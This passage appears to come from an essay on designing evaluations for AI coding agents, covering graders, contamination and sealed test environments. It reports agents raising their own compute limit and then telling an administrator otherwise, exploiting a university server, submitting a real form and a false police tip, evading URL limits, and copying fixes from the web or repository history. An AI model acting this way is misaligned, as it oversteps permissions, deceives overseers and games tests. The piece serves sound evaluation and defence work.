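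Resetting the environment also cannot recover computing power the agent has used, and an instruction may not be enough to limit that use. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, in which an agent had 100 computing credits and was told not to change the limit. The task needed more, so the agent edited a configuration file to raise the limit to 500. It later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. An evaluator should therefore enforce computing limits where the agent cannot edit them.

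Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several actions that reached real organisations. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool during an evaluation. The model found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. In another case, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead.

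Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Many websites don't make it clear which click is final, so a model can break this kind of instruction by mistake. Blocking the submission outside the model would be safer.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages was about the murder. Search Engine Journal adds that the tip described a sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal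 information, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police the following week. The police found it in their records, labelled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The harm was small partly because the police spam filter caught the tip, and evaluators should not rely on that. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all the cases minimal.

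Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. In the company's tests, its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions stopped all the reported cases. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the company already knew about those cases and future ones may differ.

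### What an offline task leaves out

Cutting the agent off from live systems removes some of the harder parts of a job. Real services slow down, reject requests without explanation and change while somebody is using them. An agent that repairs a payment page may pass every test against a simulated bank and still fail with the real one, which sometimes takes a payment and then loses the connection before confirming it. A competent engineer would expect this and make sure a second attempt doesn't charge the customer twice, but the simulation tests for this only if its designer thought to include the failure.

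Offline tests are also less likely to reveal the behaviour that worried Anthropic. A designer could build a fake website with a security flaw to see whether the agent exploits it, but would probably not think to include a university script that gives out its own code. The real web contains far more opportunities for misbehaviour than any simulation, so testing there is both informative and dangerous.

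A compromise is to let the agent read live pages but not submit anything. This would probably have stopped the false tip. It is not fully secure, though, because a request to read a page can carry a command in the web address. Anthropic limited the length of addresses that some of its tools accept, partly to prevent such attacks, but several models got around the limit with free link-shortening services.

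Companies can also keep the repeatable test offline and study live use separately. Jain reports that Cursor supplements its benchmark with controlled experiments on real users' requests. The experiments can catch changes that score well with the benchmark's graders but feel worse to developers.

### Checks before the first run

Before testing any agent, the evaluator should apply the reference solution in the exact environment the agent will use and confirm that it passes the tests. A failure means the environment or the tests are broken. The evaluator should repeat this check shortly before each evaluation, because a tool may have expired since the last one.

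A task may be impossible even if its reference solution passes, because the solution may use information that its author had but the agent doesn't. The unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A could have passed this check, so somebody who doesn't know the answer should also attempt the task.

An empty solution should fail. If it passes, the bug may have disappeared when someone changed another part of the code, or the fail-to-pass test may have been flaky from the start. For SWE-Lancer's management tasks, the equivalent is to submit random choices and record how often they succeed.

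Both checks should give the same result every time, and three repetitions are usually too few to confirm that. In the example with ten slightly flaky tests, the reference solution fails about 18% of the time, but three runs have only a 45% chance of including a failure. Fifteen runs have a 95% chance. At three to four minutes per run, fifteen runs on each of SWE-Lancer's 195 coding tasks would take roughly 150 to 200 hours of machine time, or less than half a day on 20 machines.

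## Judging whether the agent's work is good enough

The reference solution should pass and an empty one should fail, but most of what agents submit falls in between. For example, a repair might fix the bug but slow down the rest of the program. The evaluator has to decide how good the work must be to pass, and then find a person or program that can apply this standard hundreds of times.

Evaluators commonly judge an agent's work in four ways. They can run hidden tests, or have an AI model compare the work with a list of written criteria. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a software project, can say whether they would merge the change. Experts can judge drawings, reports and other work by whether they would accept it from a professional.

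| Grader | Cost | Typical error | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Skilled time to write, then very little per attempt | Failing correct code that differs from the original, or passing code that nobody would merge | A second correct solution, by someone who has not seen the original, fails |
| AI model with written criteria | Hours or days of expert time per task, then a small fee per attempt | Giving credit for work that only looks right | Its scores move away from human scores as the agents improve |
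| Maintainer's decision to merge | Skilled time for every attempt | Rejecting sound work over a matter of taste | The maintainer rejects changes that the project really merged |
| Human experts | Skilled time for every attempt, often with professional software | Judging the same work more or less strictly on different days | Two experts often disagree about the same work |

### Why a copied test misjudges code

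Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to ask for an email when a product falls below a price they choose. A developer builds the feature and writes a test for the part that decides who gets an email:

```python
alerts = {"Ana": 40, "Ben": 25}
assert find_price_drops(alerts, price=30) == ["Ana"]
```

The developer's test checks that a price of $30 triggers an email to Ana, who wants to hear about any price below $40, but not to Ben, who wants to hear only about prices below $25. An evaluator who copies this test will fail any agent that names the function differently, the same problem as with the data loader. OpenAI found this fault in many of the SWE-bench Verified tests that it audited. The test suited the developer, who only needed it to stop later edits from breaking her own code.

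The same test can also pass code that no reviewer would merge. If the prompt supplies the function's name, an agent might write a version that looks up each customer in the database separately. This makes no difference with two customers, but with two million the nightly check might run well into the next day. The agent might also copy 200 lines from the discount page or rewrite the checkout page unnecessarily. The developer had no reason to test for these problems because her own code didn't have them, and she knew a colleague would review her diff. The evaluator uses her tests without that review.

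### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written pull requests (PRs) that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The benchmark draws on these three open-source projects, among others.

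Maintainers also sometimes reject good work, so METR needed to know how strict these four were. It mixed human-written changes in with the AI's, as LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* describes, and used the acceptance rate for the human changes as a baseline. For example, if the maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI's, the AI's adjusted rate would be 35 ÷ 70, or 50%.

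On average, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the test score, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. After the adjustment, the agents' success rate was about half their benchmark score, so an agent that scored 60% would have produced mergeable work on about 30% of the tasks. LeadDev reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing changes, depending on the model. They objected to poor code quality, but also to changes that broke other code or failed to do the main job.

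With 296 changes, chance alone could move a share near one half by about six percentage points in either direction. A more serious limitation is that only four people made the decisions, and maintainers of other projects may be more lenient. The agents date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and current ones are much stronger. METR found some evidence that the merge rate was improving more slowly than the test score, but considers this evidence weaker than that for its main finding.

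Unlike human contributors, the agents also got no chance to respond to the reviews, so METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The result applies to agents that work alone and submit once, which is how most benchmarks test them.

### FrontierCode: recording a maintainer's judgement

Having a maintainer read every attempt by every new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to record maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks by more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote down what a change would need for them to merge it.

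These requirements are either blockers, which would stop a merge, or lesser matters such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements that it meets.

Some criteria are ordinary hidden tests. Others check things that tests copied from the original change usually don't cover. One check limits which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may add, so an agent that rewrote the shop's checkout page would fail. Another runs the agent's own tests on the old code to confirm that they fail. An AI model also reviews the style of the diff.

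To handle tests that depend on names, Cognition takes the unusual step of having an AI model edit the tests to fit the agent's code before running them. In the price-alert example, the model would replace `find_price_drops` with whatever the agent called its function. This should let many correct solutions pass that would otherwise fail. But the model could also make a wrong solution pass, for example by changing the expected answer from Ana to Ana and Ben.

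One task shows how strict the standard can be. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for only the first line of longer warnings, roughly like this:

```cpp
// what Opus 4.8 did
LOG_WARNING() << "Disk nearly full.\n";
std::cerr     << "Delete old backups.\n";

// what the maintainer required
LOG_WARNING() << "Disk nearly full.\n"
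              << "Delete old backups.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the program's usual channel for errors. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first version will send half of each warning to the file and half to the screen. No test of the program's current behaviour could detect this. The objection is reasonable, but the solution scores zero in FrontierCode even though the problem would take only two minutes to fix.

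Each task took its author more than 40 hours, so the whole set took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. As part of this work, the author had to test the criteria by trying to pass them with a deliberately bad solution, and then by writing a valid solution unlike the original to see whether it failed. These two checks would improve almost any set of hidden tests and take far less than 40 hours.

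Cognition reports an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In one place it describes the 81% as a drop in wrongly accepted solutions, and in another as a drop in grading errors overall, including wrongly rejected solutions. Outsiders can't check which is right because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

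In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If all three scores used the same settings, it averaged about 87% on the easiest 50. The headline score therefore depends heavily on which tasks an evaluator reports. If Cognition chose the hardest tasks by how models scored on them, low scores on those tasks were partly guaranteed.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest in its comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra for about a fifth of the cost. These scores don't show how much models have improved since June, because the June scores came from an earlier version of the test.

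### Meeting most of a request

Liu and colleagues built PACE-Bench from 43 production tasks at Alibaba to test agents on new features, which may have twenty requirements, whereas a bug fix usually has one purpose. The agent has to add a feature to an existing codebase, working from a product requirement document that sets out everything the feature must do. The median reference solution changes 1,465 lines in 15 files, far more than in Harvest.

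The price alert could be a small task of this kind, with ten requirements:

1. Each product page has an alert button.
2. The customer can enter a price.
3. The form refuses a price above the current one.
4. The shop saves the alert.
5. The shop can work out which customers to notify.
6. The email gives the product's name and new price.
7. The customer gets only one email per price drop.
8. Every email has an unsubscribe link.
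9. Customers can see their alerts on their account page.
10. The check runs every night.

An agent might do the first nine perfectly and write the code for the nightly check, but forget to add the check to the shop's schedule. The work looks finished to someone who clicks through the website, and the developer's original test passes because it calls the function directly. But the nightly check never runs, so no customer gets an email.

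PACE-Bench gives each point full credit if the agent covered it, half if the work is real but incomplete, and none if it is missing. The task's score is:

score = 100 × Σ (weight × credit) ÷ Σ weight

If the ten points have equal weights and only the tenth is missing, the agent scores 90. Liu and colleagues count a request as delivered in full only if it scores at least 95 and no point is missing, so this request doesn't count.

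But if the grader judged the unscheduled check incomplete rather than missing, the score would be exactly 95, and the useless feature would count as fully delivered. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by giving more weight to requirements that matter more to the business. If the nightly check had three times the weight of the other points, half credit for it would lower the score to 87.5.

### How reliable are the 750 points?

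To write the acceptance points, Liu and colleagues had one process extract requirements from the document alone and another list what the reference solution changed. They compared the two lists to keep incidental edits in the reference solution from becoming requirements. Business experts checked all 750 remaining points, and the team finalized them before testing any agent.

The grading has three stages. First, a mechanical check looks for clear violations. It can fail a point but never pass one. Next, a search follows the connections between parts of the program to collect the relevant code, including whatever is supposed to start it. Finally, an AI model judges each point and must cite evidence from that code. This procedure is well suited to catching the unscheduled price check, because the search would find nothing that calls it.

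Liu and colleagues also tested the evaluator on work that deserved no credit. It gave zero to empty submissions, unrelated edits and solutions for other tasks. It never gave full credit to empty functions with the expected names, but it gave them half credit three times.

Separate technical reviewers then regraded all 750 points, and the evaluator agreed with their consensus on 95.2%. That is a good result for individual points, but it leaves about 36 disagreements across 43 tasks. If these fell at random, a task with 17 points, about the average, would have a 43% chance of containing none. The count of requests delivered in full is therefore less reliable than 95.2% suggests, because one wrong verdict can change whether a task is counted.

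GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average score of 78.1, but it fully completed six of the 43 requests, or 14.0%. With so few tasks, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 27%. Average scores were a poor predictor of how many requests a model completed. Kimi-K2.6 averaged 63.1 and completed two, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 61.0 and completed four.

Incomplete features and missing connections to the rest of the program accounted for 72% of the lost credit. Task size made little difference. The models averaged 75.0 on tasks where the document stated most requirements explicitly, and 56.8 where they had to infer more than half of them. Some of the failures are easier to excuse because a human developer would ask the product manager what an unclear document meant.

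A human result would also make the 14.0% easier to interpret. The solutions that Alibaba's developers had accepted averaged 98.35, but experts confirmed that some omitted details the document explicitly required, so some of the accepted work may fail the full-delivery rule too.

### An AI judge that was three times too generous

People judge the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average in the original study, so one person would need about 46 hours to grade a model's 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI agent could do the grading instead. The agent opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's version.

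The Center set the judge's strictness using four older models, choosing a threshold that matched the 3.3% of their work that people had accepted. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge's figure for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. But it ranked both new models well above the old ones and put Opus 4.8 ahead, as people had. Across all the models, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

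The threshold probably failed because it fitted the total without ensuring that the individual verdicts were right. The judge accepted about 3% of the older models' projects, so it can't have wrongly accepted much more than 3% of their bad work. But it must have accepted at least 28 (12%) of the 225 GPT-5.5 projects that people rejected, and at least 11% of the rejected Opus 4.8 projects. Older models may have produced few bad projects that looked good enough for the judge to accept. As agents improve, more of their failures will look like successes, and a correction worked out on older models will no longer be enough.

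In one such failure by GPT-5.5, the client had supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An architect would build a 3D model of the room and have software compute the pictures from it, a process called rendering. The client could then ask to see the room from the door, or with the basin moved. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface materials. It made the picture with an image generator instead, and the result was attractive but not based on the model.

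The picture doesn't show this, so the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the room's shape. The Center argues that current agents are particularly weak at operating such software, so an AI judge tends to have the same weaknesses as the agent it is grading. This also helps explain why PACE-Bench's evaluator did better. Its evidence is code, which a model can read directly, and experts had already broken each request into specific points.

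The Center notes that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, a test of tasks from many professions, agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for human experts.

An AI judge can still be useful for choosing between two versions of an agent, which is the main purpose of tests such as CursorBench, but it should be used with care when models perform similarly. Human graders found that Opus 4.8 completed five more projects than GPT-5.5, while the judge found a difference of only two. If the evaluator needs to know how often a client would accept the work, people should grade at least a random sample from every new model.

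Models may also learn to please AI judges. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression rather than a measurement, but one would expect such behavior if a developer used similar graders in training.

### Grading AI as an employer would

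Epoch AI had models attempt its staff's work and graded the results by hand. The 11 tasks in the October 2026 test covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model had its own workspace and Google account.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading the leading models' score of 65% as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, yet it put so much information into one chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

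A hidden test could check that the numbers in that chart were right and the labels present, but the cluttered version might well have passed. A written criterion such as "the chart communicates its main point clearly" would cover the clutter, but the grader would need good design judgment to apply it.

The scores in November were further apart. Hong reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capability. No model met the employee standard, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

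The models also favored their own output over better work by people. This bias makes them worse graders and makes an agent less likely to detect that its work needs another draft.

Expert grading has its own weaknesses. Epoch's standard for a good chart is partly a matter of house style. Graders may also look harder for faults in work they know an AI made than in a colleague's. An employer could deal with this as METR did, by mixing in its own staff's work without telling graders who made what. If the staff's work met only 90% of the criteria on average, the agent's 82% would look much better than it does against a standard of 100%.

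## Keeping the solutions out of the agent's reach

A hidden test gives the same result whether an agent worked out a fix or copied it. In the Django username task, an agent could produce the two changed lines without debugging if its model had seen them in training. It could also find the merged pull request on GitHub, or find the fix in the test environment, for instance in a copy of the repository's history that continues past the date of the bug report. Each route needs its own defence, because blocking the internet has no effect on what the model learned in training, and even a brand-new task can have its fix in the history left in the container.

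### Remembered fixes and the end of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new option called `edit_only`. The task description did not explicitly ask for this option, so a programmer with only the description would have had no reason to choose that name. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1.

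OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it had not been given. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. GPT-5.2 produced the right method name and the condition that the fix had added when given part of one sentence from a bug report. Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. All the models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

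This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores, because a model may remember a fix it could have written anyway. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but gave no figure for the effect.

OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked for something the description didn't mention. For example, one task described a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests covered all three bugs that the original pull request had fixed. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems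 that o3 hadn't solved consistently.

The faulty tests made memorisation more valuable. If 82 of the 500 problems are unfair, a model that solves every fair problem and no unfair ones gets 83.6%. To improve on that, it mainly needs to know what the unfair tests require, which it can learn from having seen the solutions. The best score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

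OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probing had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In July it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, although the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

That score is suspiciously high. In an agent-assisted review, OpenAI judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, including 4.1% whose tests were too lenient. In the other 23.3%, the tests were too strict or the prompt was incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all of that 23.3% could score at most about 77%, so the leading model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, but it may also have remembered them or looked them up.

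### Looking up the fix during the test

An agent can download a fix that it doesn't remember. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor did not know which attempts had passed. In 57% of them, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost exactly. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

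Some agents in Cursor's runs found even more direct help. One came across a copy of SWE-bench online that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another was trying to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program, but the copy installed in the container already worked correctly. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

Cursor repeated the test after removing the history and blocking most of the internet. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

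If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were copies, it copied solutions to about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer copy them. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks by itself. Some of the drop may also come from losing access to ordinary documentation, but the lower score still includes any fixes the model remembered from training.

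Cursor stands to benefit from these results because it promotes CursorBench as an alternative to public benchmarks. But it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the findings more credible.

Freelance work on open-source code has the same weakness. Expensify's repaired code is public, and so are the discussions from which SWE-Lancer took the competing proposals. An agent with web access could find the fix for a coding task, or find out which proposal the manager chose. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that models with browsing might find hints or solutions online. Its staff inspected attempts by hand and found no model searching for solutions to specific tasks.

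This was useful evidence about the models of April 2025, although OpenAI didn't report how many attempts its staff read. If an agent looks up the answer in 1% of its attempts, a reader who checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no examples. That rate is plausible, since METR caught o3 exploiting faults in its tests in roughly 1% of attempts.

The inspection is weak evidence about later models. An unsealed environment raised Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point, but it raised Opus 4.8's by 14. Jain generally found smaller gaps for OpenAI's models, which may search less often. The prompt also had an effect, as agents tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. An evaluator would therefore need to inspect each new model with the exact prompt used in the test. For the offline version of SWE-Lancer, disconnecting the agent from the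 internet is simpler.

### Answers left in the environment

Cutting off the agent's internet access does not help if the answer is already in the container. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that SWE-bench Pro's containers included the repository's full history, so an agent could read the commit that fixed the bug. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, found that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 read the fix in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed, while most models did not.

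This is a little surprising, because Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing in Cursor's sealed environment. It may have mostly copied fixes that it could have written itself, or it may have behaved differently in Datacurve's harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding models that copied from the history.

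The usual remedy is to give the agent a repository with a single commit and restore the real history only for grading. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does this by moving the history to a hidden folder, and it also blocks five GitHub addresses. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may get around these measures. An agent that searched the whole disk might find the folder, so keeping the history outside the container until the agent has finished would be safer. The agent could also still reach any copies of the code on other websites.

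Cursor's environment is stricter and blocks every connection except those to approved package registries, which host software libraries for programmers to install. An agent could still find the solution there, because a registry often holds later releases of the project under test that include the fix. The evaluator would need to block those releases too.

Programmers use a repository's history to find out who changed a line and why, so deleting all of it makes the task less realistic. A better compromise, described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, is to block the network and delete only the history after the original issue. Superconductor, a software vendor, did something similar in its own test and then found no reference to the merged change in the agents' logs. However, two agents, both from Cursor, tried to download more history when they noticed that it had been cut off.

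Solutions are harder to hide when the agent can use a company's internal tools. REAP, the pipeline behind Harvest, reverses the original change in the code, but the diff remains in Meta's version-control system. Jha and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks the assistant to "address the CI failure on diff D123", meaning D123 failed the company's automatic tests. If D123 is also the reference solution, the agent can open it with its normal tools and copy the answer.

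Jha and colleagues discard requests that name the solution, but they leave the agent's tools unrestricted because it needs them for ordinary work. Developers at Meta often refer to earlier diffs by number. If a developer asks for a new filter "like the one in D098", an agent that can't open D098 may fail a task it could easily do at work. Meta would then be testing a much less capable assistant than the one its developers use.

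The filter leaves another gap, because an agent may be able to find the solution without the number. In the earlier example about deleted groups, it could list recent changes to the search code and find the fix. Meta could remove the solution from the tools' replies, but reviews and later diffs might quote the same lines. It would be easier to log every lookup and flag any attempt in which the agent opened the solution, since the evaluator knows which diff to look for.

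### Choosing tasks with less to find

Evaluators can also reduce the risk through how they choose and word tasks. None of the four common methods removes answers from the environment.

| Defence | Answer in the training data | Answer on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | Prevents this if the code stays private | Prevents this if the code stays private |
| Recent tasks | Prevents this until developers train newer models | Does not help once the fix is public |
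| Regular replacement | Limits how long a leaked task counts | Does not help if the new fixes are public |
| Rewritten requests | May make a remembered fix harder to recognise | Makes the fix harder to find |

SWE-bench Pro allows a rough comparison between public and private code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks in three sets. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Scale AI expects the licences to deter developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups. The remaining 858 come from other copyleft projects, and Scale AI does not release them.

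The first two rows below are Scale AI's launch results. The others are later scores from its leaderboards, and Wombatech is the source for the private ones.

| Model | Public set | Private set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |
| Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

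The startups' code may be harder to work on, so the last column is not a reliable measure of contamination. The gap for Opus 4.1 could also be due to chance. Contamination alone would not easily explain why Opus 4.5's score fell so much further than Opus 4.6's, since the newer model had at least as much opportunity to train on the public tasks.

The test conditions may explain part of the gap between public and private scores. Scale AI limited some models to 50 turns and allowed others 250, and GPT-5's public score has risen from 23.1% at launch to 41.8%. If the older models' private scores come from runs with the lower limit and their public scores from runs with the higher one, the measured gaps would be much too large. A fair comparison would run every model on both sets under the same conditions.

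The Remote Labor Index uses private tasks too. Scale Labs keeps 230 projects private, publishes ten as examples, and says that official scores use only the private ones. But Opus 4.8's score of 8.33% equals 20 projects out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that rate. The official scores therefore seem to include the public projects, which could add at most about four percentage points. Some of the private projects may not be secret, since the researchers found a few dozen pieces of work online.

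Recent tasks temporarily protect against memorisation. SWE-rebench, for example, used issues filed between 2 January and 1 March 2026 in 46 repositories. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on the new tasks. It attributes the difference to contamination. Contamination may be part of the explanation, but scores near a test's ceiling tend to bunch together even without it, and a two-month sample may give noisier results.

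Even a very recent task from an open-source project has a published fix, because the evaluator needs the merged change as the reference solution. An agent with web access can look up the fix on the first day of the test. Replacing tasks regularly has the same limitation, although it works better for Harvest and CursorBench, whose new tasks come largely from private code.

### Rewriting the request

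*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) tries to make public tasks hard to look up. It covers programming, websites, office work and security. The 80 programming tasks are short, casual requests that leave out the cause of the problem and come from people in five roles, such as product manager or tester. Thirty-four are based on real changes to open-source projects, including Django, 24 imitate existing libraries without copying their code, and 22 use invented projects and data.

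A request based on the username bug might read, "Two customers seem to have the same username. Can you find out how that happened and stop it?" A web search for those words probably wouldn't lead to the Django ticket. But a model trained on the current version of Django could still recognise the faulty pattern when it opens the file and write `\Z` from memory. Tencent's team acknowledges that models may have seen the original code.

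The team also disabled the agents' web search tool. This helps, but agents can still find the solutions unless the container's other connections are blocked too. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 found pull requests by querying GitHub with an ordinary command-line program.

Bug fixing had the lowest average score of any programming category, 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.94 for building data pipelines in invented projects. If models were mostly remembering published fixes, we would expect bug fixing to score higher. This is only weak evidence that the rewriting worked, because the bug reports gave little more than a symptom, while the pipeline tasks were well specified.

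Tencent published all the tasks, tests and reference solutions so that anyone can check the results, but this also lets anyone train on them. The team plans to release new versions over time and suggests canary strings, which are unique pieces of text placed in the files. Developers can exclude any document that contains the string from their training data, and evaluators can check whether a model can reproduce it. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings and password protection for published test sets. Neither measure helps with the original Django fix, which has been public for years and contains no canary string.

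### Whether models have seen internal work

Private code can also end up in training data by accident. According to razomua.media's *Grok 4.5 Released with Acknowledged Benchmark Contamination*, Cursor disclosed that an early snapshot of its codebase had entered the training data for Grok 4.5. Cursor said this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though the exact effect was unclear. It also said it had removed the data for future models. LLMReference (2026), which tracks the benchmark, does not treat Grok 4.5's scores as neutral evidence.

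Replacing the tasks wouldn't fully remove this advantage. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) distinguishes remembering a particular fix from being unusually familiar with a repository. Remembered fixes don't help with new tasks, but a model trained on Cursor's code will still have learned where things are and how its engineers name them. Cursor's engineers have the same knowledge, so using it is not exactly cheating, but the results are weak evidence of how the model would do on another company's code.

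Labs have a reason to train on their own code, since it could make their models more useful to their staff. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says that its training data includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This could include conversations in which an engineer fixed a bug with an AI assistant, and these might contain both the problem and the solution. The card does not specify whether OpenAI trains on its internal repositories, or whether it excludes the pull requests used in its tests.

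This uncertainty matters less for OpenAI's safety decisions when a model scores low on OpenAI PRs. Contamination makes a model look more capable, so a low score would be at least as reassuring if the model had seen some of the answers. A high score is harder to interpret because it could reflect either real research ability or memorized answers.

Other companies' code can reach AI developers through coding assistants. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* reports a researcher's finding that xAI's assistant had sent about 27,800 times as much data as its task required. The privacy setting reportedly made no difference. According to The Hacker News (2026), the uploads stopped on 13 July after a change on xAI's servers, but xAI had not confirmed whether the change was permanent or applied to every account. It is unknown whether xAI trained any model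 on this code.

Assistants also have to send some code to a model in normal use, and an assistant helped write Harvest's reference solutions. Jha and colleagues describe Meta's codebase as unseen by models. The code may well be absent from the models' training data if Meta's agreements with outside developers prohibit training on it, but a direct test would be more convincing. Meta could give each model the beginnings of old private functions and ask it to write the rest, then do the same with functions written that week. If a model reproduced unusual names and comments much more often for the old functions, the old code was probably in its training data.

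## Protecting confidential code while letting outsiders check the result

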